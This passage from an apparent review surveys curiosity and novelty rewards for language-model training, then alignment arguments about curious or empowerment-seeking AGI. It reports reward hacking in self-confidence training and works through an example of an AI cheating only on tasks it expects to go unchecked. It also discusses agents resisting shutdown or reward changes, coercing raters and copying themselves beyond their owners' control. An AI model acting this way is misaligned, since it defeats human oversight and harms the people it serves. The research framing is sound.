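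Perplexity depends only on the model's probabilities. Observations contain information from outside the model, as do score estimates, which are trained on the task reward.

### A novelty bonus beside learned preferences

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a prediction-error bonus to RLHF. Their mixed reward at each token is

r = R − βD + η r_I

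Here R is the preference model's score for the finished answer, βD is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and η is the mixing weight.

The bonus is the prediction error of a small network, which takes a numerical description of the text so far, along with the next token, and predicts the description of the longer text. The bonus is set to zero when the language model chose its most likely token, to avoid rewarding text that could hardly have continued any other way.

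Sun and colleagues tested the method on summarising posts and on following instructions, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 and 3 billion. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The table gives the results for summaries, with variety measured as the share of word sequences that were distinct:

| Model | Variety before RLHF | After RLHF | With the bonus | Preference score after RLHF | With the bonus |
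|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus restored between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, without lowering the preference score. It restored only 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning, measured by how similar the ten answers were. Much of the gain may therefore come from saying the same things in different words, which is of little use to someone who wants ten different ideas.

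Sun and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as the small network learns, but their rescaling step, which subtracts the mean bonus and divides by the variance, works against this. For example, bonuses of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, but if learning shrinks them to 0.1 and 0.3, they become −10 and 10. Dividing by the standard deviation would give −1 and 1 in both cases, so the bonus would still not fade. The theoretical guarantees for fading bonuses therefore don't apply to this method.

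### Paying for improbable answers and disagreement

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, apply the idea to mathematics problems with checkable answers. They use two bonuses. One rises with the perplexity of the model's whole answer. The other uses a critic, the part of the training program that estimates the return from an unfinished answer. Their critic has K separate outputs on top of one shared language model, and the bonus is the standard deviation of the K estimates:

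B = SD(V₁, …, V_K)

The bonus is about 0.24 if three outputs estimate 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and zero if all three estimate 0.5. A factor α rescales the bonus, a ratio κ limits its size, and a weight ω_t, which can change during training, sets how much the bonus counts.

The case for the perplexity bonus is that it treats right and wrong answers differently in a useful way. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the bonus is 0.1 for a likely answer and 0.4 for an unlikely one. The totals are then:

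| | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Training most strongly favours unusual correct answers and discourages confident mistakes. The limit on the bonus matters because a bonus above 2 could make a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three points over ordinary training on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Each AIME test set has 30 problems, so that is roughly one more problem solved. The gain is useful, but small enough that the experiment needs repeating with other models and subjects.

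### Rewarding confidence instead

Another method from 2025, Intuitor, rewards nearly the opposite. Zhao, Kang and colleagues describe it in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It uses no outside reward and trains the model on its own confidence, which they measure by how far its probabilities for the next token are from an even spread:

confidence = average over tokens of KL(even spread ‖ model's probabilities)

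The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. Small Qwen models trained this way on mathematics problems did about as well on mathematics tests as models trained on correct answers, and better on some programming tests.

Intuitor and the perplexity bonus can both help because a model's confident answers are right more often than its other answers. Making the model more confident therefore raises its score at first. But this training can't correct mistakes the model makes confidently, and it discourages the model from looking for alternatives.

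In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues report that rewards of this kind helped untuned models early in training, but that further training left them worse than when they started. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This worked for a time, but then the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right, and its performance collapsed. Zhao and colleagues also saw reward hacking when they used an unchanging copy of the model to measure confidence. The trained model began adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the average confidence.

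Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, removed even the confidence score. They took the idea from experiments in which rats explored a maze without food, then quickly found their way to food when it appeared. In the first phase, training treated every answer the model gave as equally good. The second phase rewarded correct answers.

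The first phase alone raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six mathematics tests from 9.4% to 22.3%. With both phases it reached 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for rewarded training alone. All six models scored higher with both phases than with rewarded training alone, by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

These results are weak evidence that exploration helps. The first phase had no novelty bonus or anything else that favoured answers the model had not tried. The Llama model initially scored 23% on a set of school arithmetic problems on which Meta had reported about 84%, so it may mostly have learned to format its answers for the grading program. The largest advantage, 3.1 points, came mainly from solving five more problems on two short tests. The settings also allow 500 steps for each kind of training, so the models with two phases may have trained for twice as long.

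Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that training without reward improves performance. However, the proof assumes most of what it needs to establish, because it takes for granted that the tokens the model favours more than its starting version did are the more useful ones.

### When gibberish counts as novel

A random string of words has high perplexity and resembles no earlier answer, so a simple novelty bonus pays well for it. This is the text model's version of the noisy-TV problem, and it can arise even with a tiny bonus. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to a question, and each answer's reward becomes

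(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all four answers are wrong, three are ordinary, and the fourth is gibberish with a slightly larger bonus. The formula gives the gibberish 1.73, the same as it would give a single right answer among three equally wrong ones. How much larger the bonus is makes no difference, because the division cancels it. Adding the bonus after this step, or leaving out questions the model never answers correctly, would avoid the problem.

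The usual way to prevent gibberish is to penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model would write a piece of gibberish once for every million times it wrote a sensible answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would write the two equally often only if the gibberish received 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 1.4 more reward. With a weight of 0.001, a difference of 0.014 is enough. A strong penalty therefore keeps text readable, but it also discourages the unusual good answers that the bonus is meant to encourage.

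The rule against rewarding the most likely token doesn't stop gibberish from earning the bonus, since gibberish consists almost entirely of unlikely tokens. Disagreement among critics is safer than perplexity here, because critics trained on enough nonsense marked wrong all predict a low score for it, and the bonus disappears even though the nonsense is still improbable. A program can also penalise text that a separate classifier identifies as gibberish, but the model may then find nonsense that the classifier accepts.

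### Curiosity about something outside the text

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most of these methods should not be called curiosity. They say a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes during the task, and chooses actions for what it expects to learn. It also keeps what it has learned after the observations are no longer in its context. An open-ended curious agent must also choose its own questions. Sampling many varied answers from a fixed model meets none of these conditions. They criticise the perplexity bonus in *CDE* because it measures the model's output instead of its knowledge of the world.

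This dispute is partly about a word, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers are useful. But it affects which evidence applies. Experiments with curious agents in games can't support a perplexity bonus, because those agents earned reward for what they found in the game. Infants who banged a toy that had apparently passed through a wall also come closer to this description than a model that rewords its answer does.

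One objection is that a language model does learn during a task, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that the model still doesn't choose actions in order to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text is gone. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this kind of learning could at least supply a curiosity reward. Such a reward would take little computation, because the program could measure learning without retraining anything.

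Their candidate reward compares how well the model predicts all later observations with and without the latest one in its prompt. They prove that no finite calculation from such predictions equals information gain in every environment. One difficulty is that an observation can improve predictions without revealing anything new about the environment. In the corridor from earlier, seeing the robot in room 3 helps to predict that it will be in room 2, 3 or 4 next, but reveals nothing new about how the corridor works. The reward counts this help as well as what the model learns about the environment. If each observation depends only on the latest action and not on the previous state, this error disappears, and the reward approaches information gain as the episode gets longer.

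The experiments covered three tasks of that simpler kind, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In Mastermind without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as training on the task itself. When one colour in each game produced random feedback, the agent trained on surprise did worse than random guessing, while the candidate reward still worked. The predictors were transformers, the type of network used in language models, but Elmoznino and colleagues built them for these tasks. They warn that the probabilities of large general models are often unreliable, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

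Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, tested a bonus that does depend on the environment. Their agent, a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, writes down what it expects to see before it acts. A small network translates this prediction into the form used for images, and the bonus is the distance between the translated prediction and what the agent then sees. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, navigation and control of a robot arm. With frequent outside rewards, the bonus raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86. With sparse rewards, it raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.80, and success in the box-pushing puzzle from 0.61 to 0.74.

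The mixing weight again had a narrow useful range. Weights of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best, and 0.5 distracted the agent. The bonus also tended to vanish too early, because the small network learned to translate the predictions before the agent had learned much about its surroundings. Li and colleagues restored the bonus by resetting that network whenever its error stopped changing. Success rates rose after the resets, but with resetting, the bonus no longer fades naturally to eventually leave only the task reward.

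Another risk is that the agent, which writes the prediction on which its bonus depends, could earn a larger bonus by writing vague or erratic predictions. The version with frequent rewards also scored the quality of the agent's reasoning, which probably discourages this. Without that score, the agent's success in the box-pushing puzzle fell from 0.85 to 0.67, though it still did slightly better than an agent with neither the score nor the bonus.

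Curiosity can also guide an agent without being part of its reward. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, measured a phone-operating agent's surprise by how much its description of the next screen changed once it saw that screen. When enough surprise had built up in an app, the program looked up information about how the app works. This improved task success by six percentage points on average. Because the agent is not rewarded for surprise, there is no need to weight curiosity against outside reward, and the agent has no reason to seek out static.

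### Which goals a model chooses

A model that directs its own learning has to decide what to practise. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people. Players could try to brew any of six potions by finding the right sequence of two or four ingredients. After a short practice, they had 144 free attempts and then took an unannounced test on all the potions. Nobody received extra pay for learning the recipes.

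People gradually worked out the recipes and often practiced them one after another. They succeeded in 40% of their free attempts and answered 64% of the test questions correctly. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people in the free attempts, but their success rates were much lower in the test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Three of the five models chose easy potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and scored almost perfectly on the six recipes, but its 50 runs varied less than people did.

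Asking models to reason step by step raised their success rates, but the differences in choice mostly remained. Asking them to act as human participants had little effect. The conclusions stayed the same when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the original on-screen version. Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently and that the game is simple.

Repeating a solved potion brings success but no learning progress. In the experiments described earlier, many adults and four-year-olds followed learning progress, but training on human writing evidently didn't give most of these models the same habit. A designer who wants a model to practise what it can still improve at will probably have to reward that directly rather than rely on the model to choose such goals itself.

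### Effects beyond the test tasks

These trials don't show whether a curiosity bonus changes how well a model follows people's wishes in situations it wasn't trained for. Sun and colleagues measured quality with the same preference model that supplied the training reward, so answers that this model overrated would also raise the score. They also report that GPT-4 gave the curious models higher marks on MT-Bench, a separate set of conversations. This is some evidence that quality held up, but GPT-4's marks may share the preference model's faults, such as overrating flattery. Scores in mathematics don't measure how well a model follows people's wishes.

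A curiosity bonus could help the trained model find and exploit the preference model's errors, as it could with a learned model of a caregiver. But it might also keep the model giving frank answers that it would otherwise abandon for sycophantic ones. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in η. People, rather than the preference model, would then judge both copies on honesty, on refusing harmful requests and on obeying instructions that restrict what the model may do.

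## Arguments about far more capable agents

In the experiments so far, researchers could watch, stop and retrain their agents. No experiment settles how a mixed reward would work in an agent more capable than its supervisors, so this part of the debate consists of arguments, mostly in essays and blog posts. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out complex projects such as inventing new technology, or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The alignment problem is how to get such a system to pursue what its designers intend.

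### Would a curious AI keep people?

The simplest proposal uses no outside reward. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he suggested making its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

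In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to Musk's argument, which works only if an AI that is interested in humans would also protect them. Alexander points out that scientists are interested in fruit flies but don't protect them. He adds that a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations.

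An AI's interest in people can also run out. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Suppose that watching a free human society yields 100 units of information in the first year and 10% less in each later year, while using the same land and energy for other experiments would yield a steady 20 units a year. The society would yield more for 16 years, but in the 17th it would yield only 18.5 units, and the AI would learn more by clearing it away. A curiosity reward has to fade to stop an agent from watching static forever, but here the fading would remove the AI's only reason to keep people.

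A defender of Musk's view could reply that people keep inventing things. If new art, science and politics kept the yield above 20 units, the AI would never switch. Destroying humanity would also be irreversible, so a patient AI might hold back in case it later thought of new questions. But under both replies, the AI has a reason to leave people alone only as long as their ordinary lives teach it more than anything else it could do with the same resources, and it would have a reason to start a war or a famine if that would teach it more.

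*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) formally defines a maximally curious AI, an ideal agent whose only aim is to learn which world it is in. The agent assigns a starting probability to every world a computer program could generate, giving simpler worlds more weight, and chooses actions for their expected information gain. The paper shows that the agent does not mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never leave.

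Nothing in this agent's reward refers to people. If Hₙ is the entropy of its beliefs after n observations, its total reward without discounting is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{N−1} − H_N) = H₀ − H_N

The agent's total curiosity reward can't exceed H₀, its initial uncertainty. With a million equally likely worlds, that is about 20 bits. If facts about people account for 3 of those bits, the agent earns the same 3 bits whether it learns them by talking to people or by dissecting them. Once it has learned them, the curiosity reward gives it no reason either to harm people or to spare them.

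Avoiding traps could also make the agent hard to supervise. An agent that is switched off learns nothing more, so one that understood this would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. No computer could run the ideal agent, so its behaviour doesn't predict what a trained system would do. But its behaviour is evidence that solving the noisy-TV problem would not make a curious agent safe for people.

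### Could anyone build one?

Alexander also doubts that developers could make an AI maximally curious if they tried. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI rewarded for doing things that look curious might go on to discover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. But it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate what it is trying to understand.

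These examples assume that people judge what looks curious, so the reward is an approval signal. A program could calculate information gain instead, but then the designer has to choose the right formula. Alexander notes that random noise scores higher than people on some formal measures of complexity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply to Musk in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They say his plan has already misfired because nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

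This is good evidence that instructions don't reliably produce a truth-seeking chatbot, but weak evidence about curiosity rewards, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe a change to Grok's instructions, not training on such a reward. They also argue, independently of Grok, that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to turn resources into truths.

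Alexander's practical advice is to build AI that follows orders first. Its owner could then order it to be curious, and to stop if it began to hurt people. The second order would not work on an AI that cared only about satisfying its curiosity. This is an argument for keeping r_E in the mixed reward.

### Curiosity as a requirement for capability

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like the human brain, expects developers to build something close to the mixed reward. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he sorts the drives a designer could build into an AI by whether intelligence requires them. Curiosity is probably required, because an agent that knows nothing needs a drive to explore. Sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness are not required, since some sociopaths are highly competent without the usual social drives. Designers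 can also invent drives that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

Byrnes expects developers to combine curiosity with invented drives because both are easy to program and work well at first. Sympathy is harder to include, since nobody knows exactly how the brain produces it. A weak AI rewarded for a high bank balance might learn to trade shares, while a more capable one might break into the bank's computers. Curiosity would help it discover that it could.

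Byrnes has also argued that curiosity works against alignment even though capability requires it. An AI outside a burning house should try to save the person inside, without feeling torn because it wants to see how people behave in a fire. The theory of fading bonuses offers some reassurance, since the AI would gain less information from each fire it watched, but the theory concerns the policy the agent ends up with and not the harm it may do before the bonus fades. A detour made out of curiosity only delays the score by a few steps in a game, but during the first fire it could let the person die.

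An agent has to find out what people want, but it wouldn't need curiosity for this if it were rewarded for helping them, because that reward would already give it a reason to ask. A bonus for learning would add a reason to find out things that don't help anyone.

### Whether curiosity needs a pull towards people

Byrnes argues that curiosity alone would also be undirected. An AI might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds or running Rule 110, a simple rule that produces endlessly complex patterns by repeatedly updating a row of cells. He suggests that children avoid this because the brainstem draws newborns' attention to faces and speech, and that an AGI may need a similar pull, at least early in training. The mechanism can be crude, since the brainstem's face detector seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

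Whether Rule 110 would hold an agent's attention depends on the reward formula. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from running a rule it already knew, because it could work out every result in advance. A real agent can't, so a reward for improving its predictions could continue as long as it kept finding regularities. Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck on random static, but it doesn't keep the agent from getting stuck on a useless subject with plenty to learn.

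Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks people develop an interest in others, and later in social status, without an innate drive for either. Byrnes set out their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. On Cannell's account, infants learn to predict what they perceive, and choose actions for their information value and for empowerment, which he and Byrnes treat loosely as having many options in the future. An infant learns to control its own limbs this way. It then discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods strongly affect what it can do, and tries to influence those too.

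Byrnes replies that an infant can't work out which actions will give it more options later. Evolution therefore produced rough substitutes, such as fear of heights, which work without that calculation. These substitutes are especially useful where mistakes are fatal, because no animal can learn from repeated falls off a cliff. Adults also do things that increase their influence without knowing why. A quick-tempered person may benefit because others learn not to provoke them, but that isn't why they get angry.

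Cannell and Byrnes agree on more than this suggests. Cannell accepts that people have innate sexual preferences and innate social instincts that support altruism. When Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, Cannell called the estimate reasonable. They disagree mainly about how much of that reward function matters.

Doyle and colleagues' simulated infants give Cannell's argument some support, since several kinds of curiosity drew them to a caregiver even though they had no built-in interest in people. But their room held little else to be curious about. A better test would let the simulated infants choose among thousands of things. The question of whether curiosity would lead to an interest in people doesn't arise in the same way for language models, because their training text is mostly written by people and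 largely about them.

### Whether empowerment is enough

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell argues that empowerment drives most human learning, with curiosity as a subgoal, and gives rise to much of the complexity of human values. People with very different final aims all benefit from having more options, so an AI could help them by increasing their options, even without knowing what each of them wants. Cannell also warns that selfish and altruistic AIs would both seek power at first, so people couldn't tell them apart by their words and actions.

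It matters whose empowerment the AI is rewarded for. The robot in the corridor had no empowerment when its doors were locked. If a supervisor holds the key and the robot is rewarded for its own empowerment, it has a reason to take the key. Cannell therefore proposes an AI that increases humanity's empowerment instead.

Byrnes objects that people want options in order to use them. Suppose a woman has saved enough for any one of eight holidays, which gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits of choice. Once she has spent the money on one, she can no longer choose any of the others, and the 3 bits fall to zero. An AI rewarded for her empowerment would therefore prefer that she never go, or even want to.

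Cannell answers that the AI's goal could have a fixed date. If the AI maximised people's empowerment in 2048, its goal would not depend on what they did with it in 2049, and a learned model of their short-term wishes could be used to look after them in the meantime. Byrnes accepts that a stable goal with a fixed date would avoid this particular problem, but he still fears that the AI would change people before then. For example, if automatic contracts gave people more options than trust and friendship did, the AI might replace those feelings with contracts.

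Cannell replies that the AI would need a conservative model of what counts as humanity, so that it couldn't change people very much. But this model and the model of short-term wishes would together have to describe most of what people value. Empowerment may reduce how much a designer has to specify about the distant future, but the designer still needs an r_E that represents what people care about now.

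### Switching curiosity off

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need a curiosity reward early in training but could probably do without one later. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information once it has learned that this helps with inventing. People do the same when they read a boring book because they need the information in it. Similarly, a chess program rewarded only for winning learns to protect its queen without a separate reward for doing so.

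The theory supports this for an ideal agent. The Bayes-optimal learner described by Lidayan and colleagues already explores exactly as much as its task justifies, so a curiosity bonus can only leave its choices unchanged or make them worse. It is less clear when a real agent is good enough to do without the bonus. Fading the bonus hurt scores in Montezuma's Revenge, although those agents couldn't reason about why exploring was useful. Switching curiosity off too early produces an agent that overlooks things, but waiting too long may leave a very capable agent still trying to satisfy its curiosity.

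Setting λ to zero also changes only the reward, not what the agent has already learned to value. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that many learning agents judge plans by their value estimates and receive the reward only after acting. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug although taking it would be rewarding, and some recovering addicts take medicine that blocks the reward. To an outside observer, these recovering addicts are editing their own reward function to match their present values.

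Further training at λ = 0 should gradually correct a weak agent, because exploring for its own sake no longer earns reward. A capable agent that had come to value exploration itself might anticipate the change and try to prevent it. This is a reason to lower λ while supervisors can still check the effect, and to test whether the agent's behaviour changes with the reward.

### Errors in both rewards

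The mixed reward has two faults if curiosity isn't aligned with human interests and the approval used in training only partly tracks them. Joshua Hewson calls this "double misalignment" in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024). The paper warns that a gap between an AI's intrinsic and extrinsic motivations could lead to deceptive or harmful behaviour.

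Combining two flawed rewards need not be worse than using one, because each can limit the other's effects. If raters dislike risky experiments, their disapproval can restrain a curious agent, and curiosity can keep an agent from only flattering its raters. But raters can penalize only what they see. Suppose a forbidden experiment would earn the agent a weighted curiosity reward, λr_I, of 1, and disapproval would subtract 5. The agent gains on average from the experiment if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Halving λ lowers this threshold to 10% and doubling λ raises it to 40%, so people have to watch the agent more closely when curiosity has more weight.

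### Rewards that see only behaviour

The same problem can arise without curiosity. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Game points and ratings are behaviorist rewards, but prediction error and information gain are not, because they depend on what the agent expected or believed. If two agents open the same door, only the one that didn't know what was behind it gains information. Visit counts are a borderline case because an observer could keep the same count.

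In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on behaviour will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying look the same from outside, and he thinks the AI will learn to avoid getting caught.

Suppose an AI does 100 tasks and a supervisor checks 20 of them. Cheating earns 1 extra point on an unchecked task and loses 10 points on a checked one. The results are:

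| Policy | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0 |
| Always cheat | 80 − 200 = −120 |
| Cheat only on unchecked tasks | 80 |

An AI that cheats only on unchecked tasks looks the same to the supervisor as one that never cheats, but it gets more reward. To do this, it must know which tasks the supervisor will check. If the supervisor checks 20% of tasks at random, and a cheat gains 1 when unchecked and loses 10 when checked, cheating is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the AI does better by being honest. Cheating is worthwhile only on tasks where the AI puts the chance of a check below 1 in 11. Random checks can therefore keep a weak agent honest, but a more capable agent will be better at identifying tasks that are unlikely to be checked.

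Adding a curiosity reward doesn't solve this, because r_E still depends only on behaviour, even though the total reward now also depends on the agent's thoughts. Curiosity might even lead the agent to find out how the checks work.

Byrnes's conclusion is stronger than this example supports. He says that behaviour-only rewards are doomed to lead to scheming, but this would require the habit of cheating unseen on small tasks to grow into plans for escaping control. That could happen, but the agent might instead learn only a narrow trick for one kind of task. Byrnes applies the argument to AGI that learns as the brain does, and to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. A model that learned most of its abilities from human writing may have picked up human habits of both honesty and deceit, and a rating then strengthens one or the other.

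### What praise does in people

Children also learn from adults who see only some of what they do, yet many grow up to behave well in private. Byrnes explains this by drives that reward people for their thoughts. The most important one, which he calls "Approval Reward", makes a person feel good when they believe that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. Imagining that approval when the other person is absent brings a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes suggests that people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day and experience it as pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud of wearing them even when alone.

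For this to last, the brain has to reward imagined approval as well as real approval. Byrnes uses a spider to explain why. A simple innate detector can respond to a large spider in view, but not to one that the person only knows is nearby. If the brain penalized only a spider in view, people would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. He thinks the brain instead learns to predict its own innate reactions and treats the prediction as a real signal, so knowing about the spider stays unpleasant.

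*Reward Function Design* describes a thought experiment about morality. A supernatural being offers a person a series of increasingly bad bargains that harm distant aliens, ending with billions of deaths in exchange for a bubble tea, and promises that nobody will ever know. Most people would refuse, because thinking about what they were doing would bother them even if it stayed secret. An AI trained on a reward that depends only on behaviour has no comparable reason to refuse, because undetected harm never reduces its reward.

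On this account, a parent's praise works because the child already has a drive to be liked and admired. The parent influences whose approval the child cares about and what earns it, but doesn't create the drive. A machine, by contrast, gets no reward for pleasing the rater beyond the high rating itself. Even Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learned model of a caregiver scored only the agent's actions, not its thoughts about the caregiver.

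Byrnes also mentions attempts to teach empathy to psychopaths, which apparently left them better at faking it. If that is right, the effect of such lessons depends on the learner's drives. But the evidence is an anecdote from a popular book, and the rest of the theory is an unconfirmed proposal about brain circuits. Children might instead behave well in private because they have learned rules and rarely consider whether anyone is watching.

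### Doubts about copying human drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks whether Approval Reward would work in an AI far more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted, and he doesn't recommend simply copying it into a machine. His own honesty seems to depend partly on imagining that he gets caught, but a superintelligence could be sure that it wouldn't get caught. An AI that wanted admiration might also brainwash people into admiring it.

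Byrnes answers that pride can work without an audience. People are sometimes motivated by how they would look to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash the character. He also notices that he would dislike being caught lying even by someone who wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he values being honest as well as avoiding blame. He thinks a machine could have similar motives that would survive a great imbalance of power, but that this wouldn't happen automatically.

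An AI can also win a person's approval without being honest, as long as it comes across well to that person. Byrnes therefore expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Raters' preference for agreeable answers produces the same fault in chatbots.

Byrnes considers adding a related drive, "Sympathy Reward", which makes a person feel good when they believe a friend feels good. On its own it would be dangerous, because a powerful AI could maximise people's pleasure by keeping everybody drugged. He hopes that approval would counteract this. He argues that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should work.

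This is the problem of the mixing weight again, and the argument has a gap. Suppose an AI scores each plan by s × pleasure + norms, where s is the strength of sympathy:

| Plan | Pleasure | Fit with norms |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 55 |
| Help them live as they choose | 60 | 50 |
| Keep everybody drugged | 100 | 0 |

The AI chooses to help if s is between about 0.08 and 1.25. If it invents a drug that raises the pleasure of the last plan to 1,000, drugging people beats helping them once s is above about 0.05. Below 0.08 the AI would still rather leave people alone than help them, so no value of s makes helping the best plan. Greater capability can therefore eliminate the safe range. A rule that rejected any plan with a norms score below 40 would avoid this, but it would make safety depend entirely on how the AI judged what the norms were. Byrnes allows for combinations more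 complicated than a weighted sum and leaves the right balance open.

Deciding whom the AI should care about is just as hard. An AI that cares about too little might treat people as people treat bacteria, while one that cares about too much might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The designers would also have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings inside a learned model, so that the reward could depend on them.

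### Curiosity and approval without a sum

Byrnes's most hopeful idea combines a form of curiosity with approval, but not by adding the two rewards together. Suppose an AI dislikes confusion and loves understanding things. This alone does nothing for safety, since any agent with a goal benefits from understanding its situation. But if the AI also has Approval Reward, its love of understanding may lead it to admire others who think clearly, and then to take pride in being clear and honest itself. Byrnes compares this to a man who loves wine, comes to admire wine experts and grows proud of being one.

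He prefers this to relying on people's approval alone, because the AI's pride would then start from something it already valued. In the mixed reward, enough praise makes up for learning nothing, whereas in the approach he prefers, curiosity would affect whose approval mattered and for what. Psychologists find something similar in children, whose interest in an activity can depend on the reward they were promised for it.

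The support for this idea is thin. Byrnes bases it partly on his own temperament and admits that the AI he describes would resemble him. He is unsure of the mechanism, and he finds the plan so convoluted that he asks whether it could survive new technology or an AI that modified itself. But he also thinks nobody would have had this idea without studying people, which suggests to him that there may be simpler ones to find.

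### Rewards grounded in human feedback

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about rewards that depend on the outside world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose using people's feedback to choose which measurements count as reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the system adjusts the combination based on how satisfied the user says they are.

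This has advantages over rating every action. The agent can learn from thousands of measurements for each judgment by the user, and it can discover good methods that no rater would have recognised in advance. A bad measurement also doesn't have to stay in the reward. For example, if the agent raises the step count by persuading the user to put the tracker on a dog, the user can complain and the system can give steps less weight.

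The weakness is that both levels respond only to what people or instruments can detect. If the user never finds out about the dog, the step count and the user's satisfaction both go up. A more capable agent might influence the feedback directly. Byrnes gives the extreme example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to rate it well. Choosing among many measurements doesn't help if a capable agent could exploit any of them. Some plans, such as the agent copying itself to computers its owners don't control, also leave no time for a correction.

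Silver and Sutton's approach is therefore strongest where users notice mistakes and can reverse them, as they can in most of what present agents do. For more capable agents, Byrnes looks mainly to rewards modelled on human social drives, despite his doubts about them. He also discusses halting or limiting the training that shapes an agent's motives before the agent learns to exploit its reward. He thinks this can help, but warns that the agent's motives may then depend on the order in which it learned things and may not extend sensibly to new situations. He expects that stopping after a fixed time would be too crude to work.
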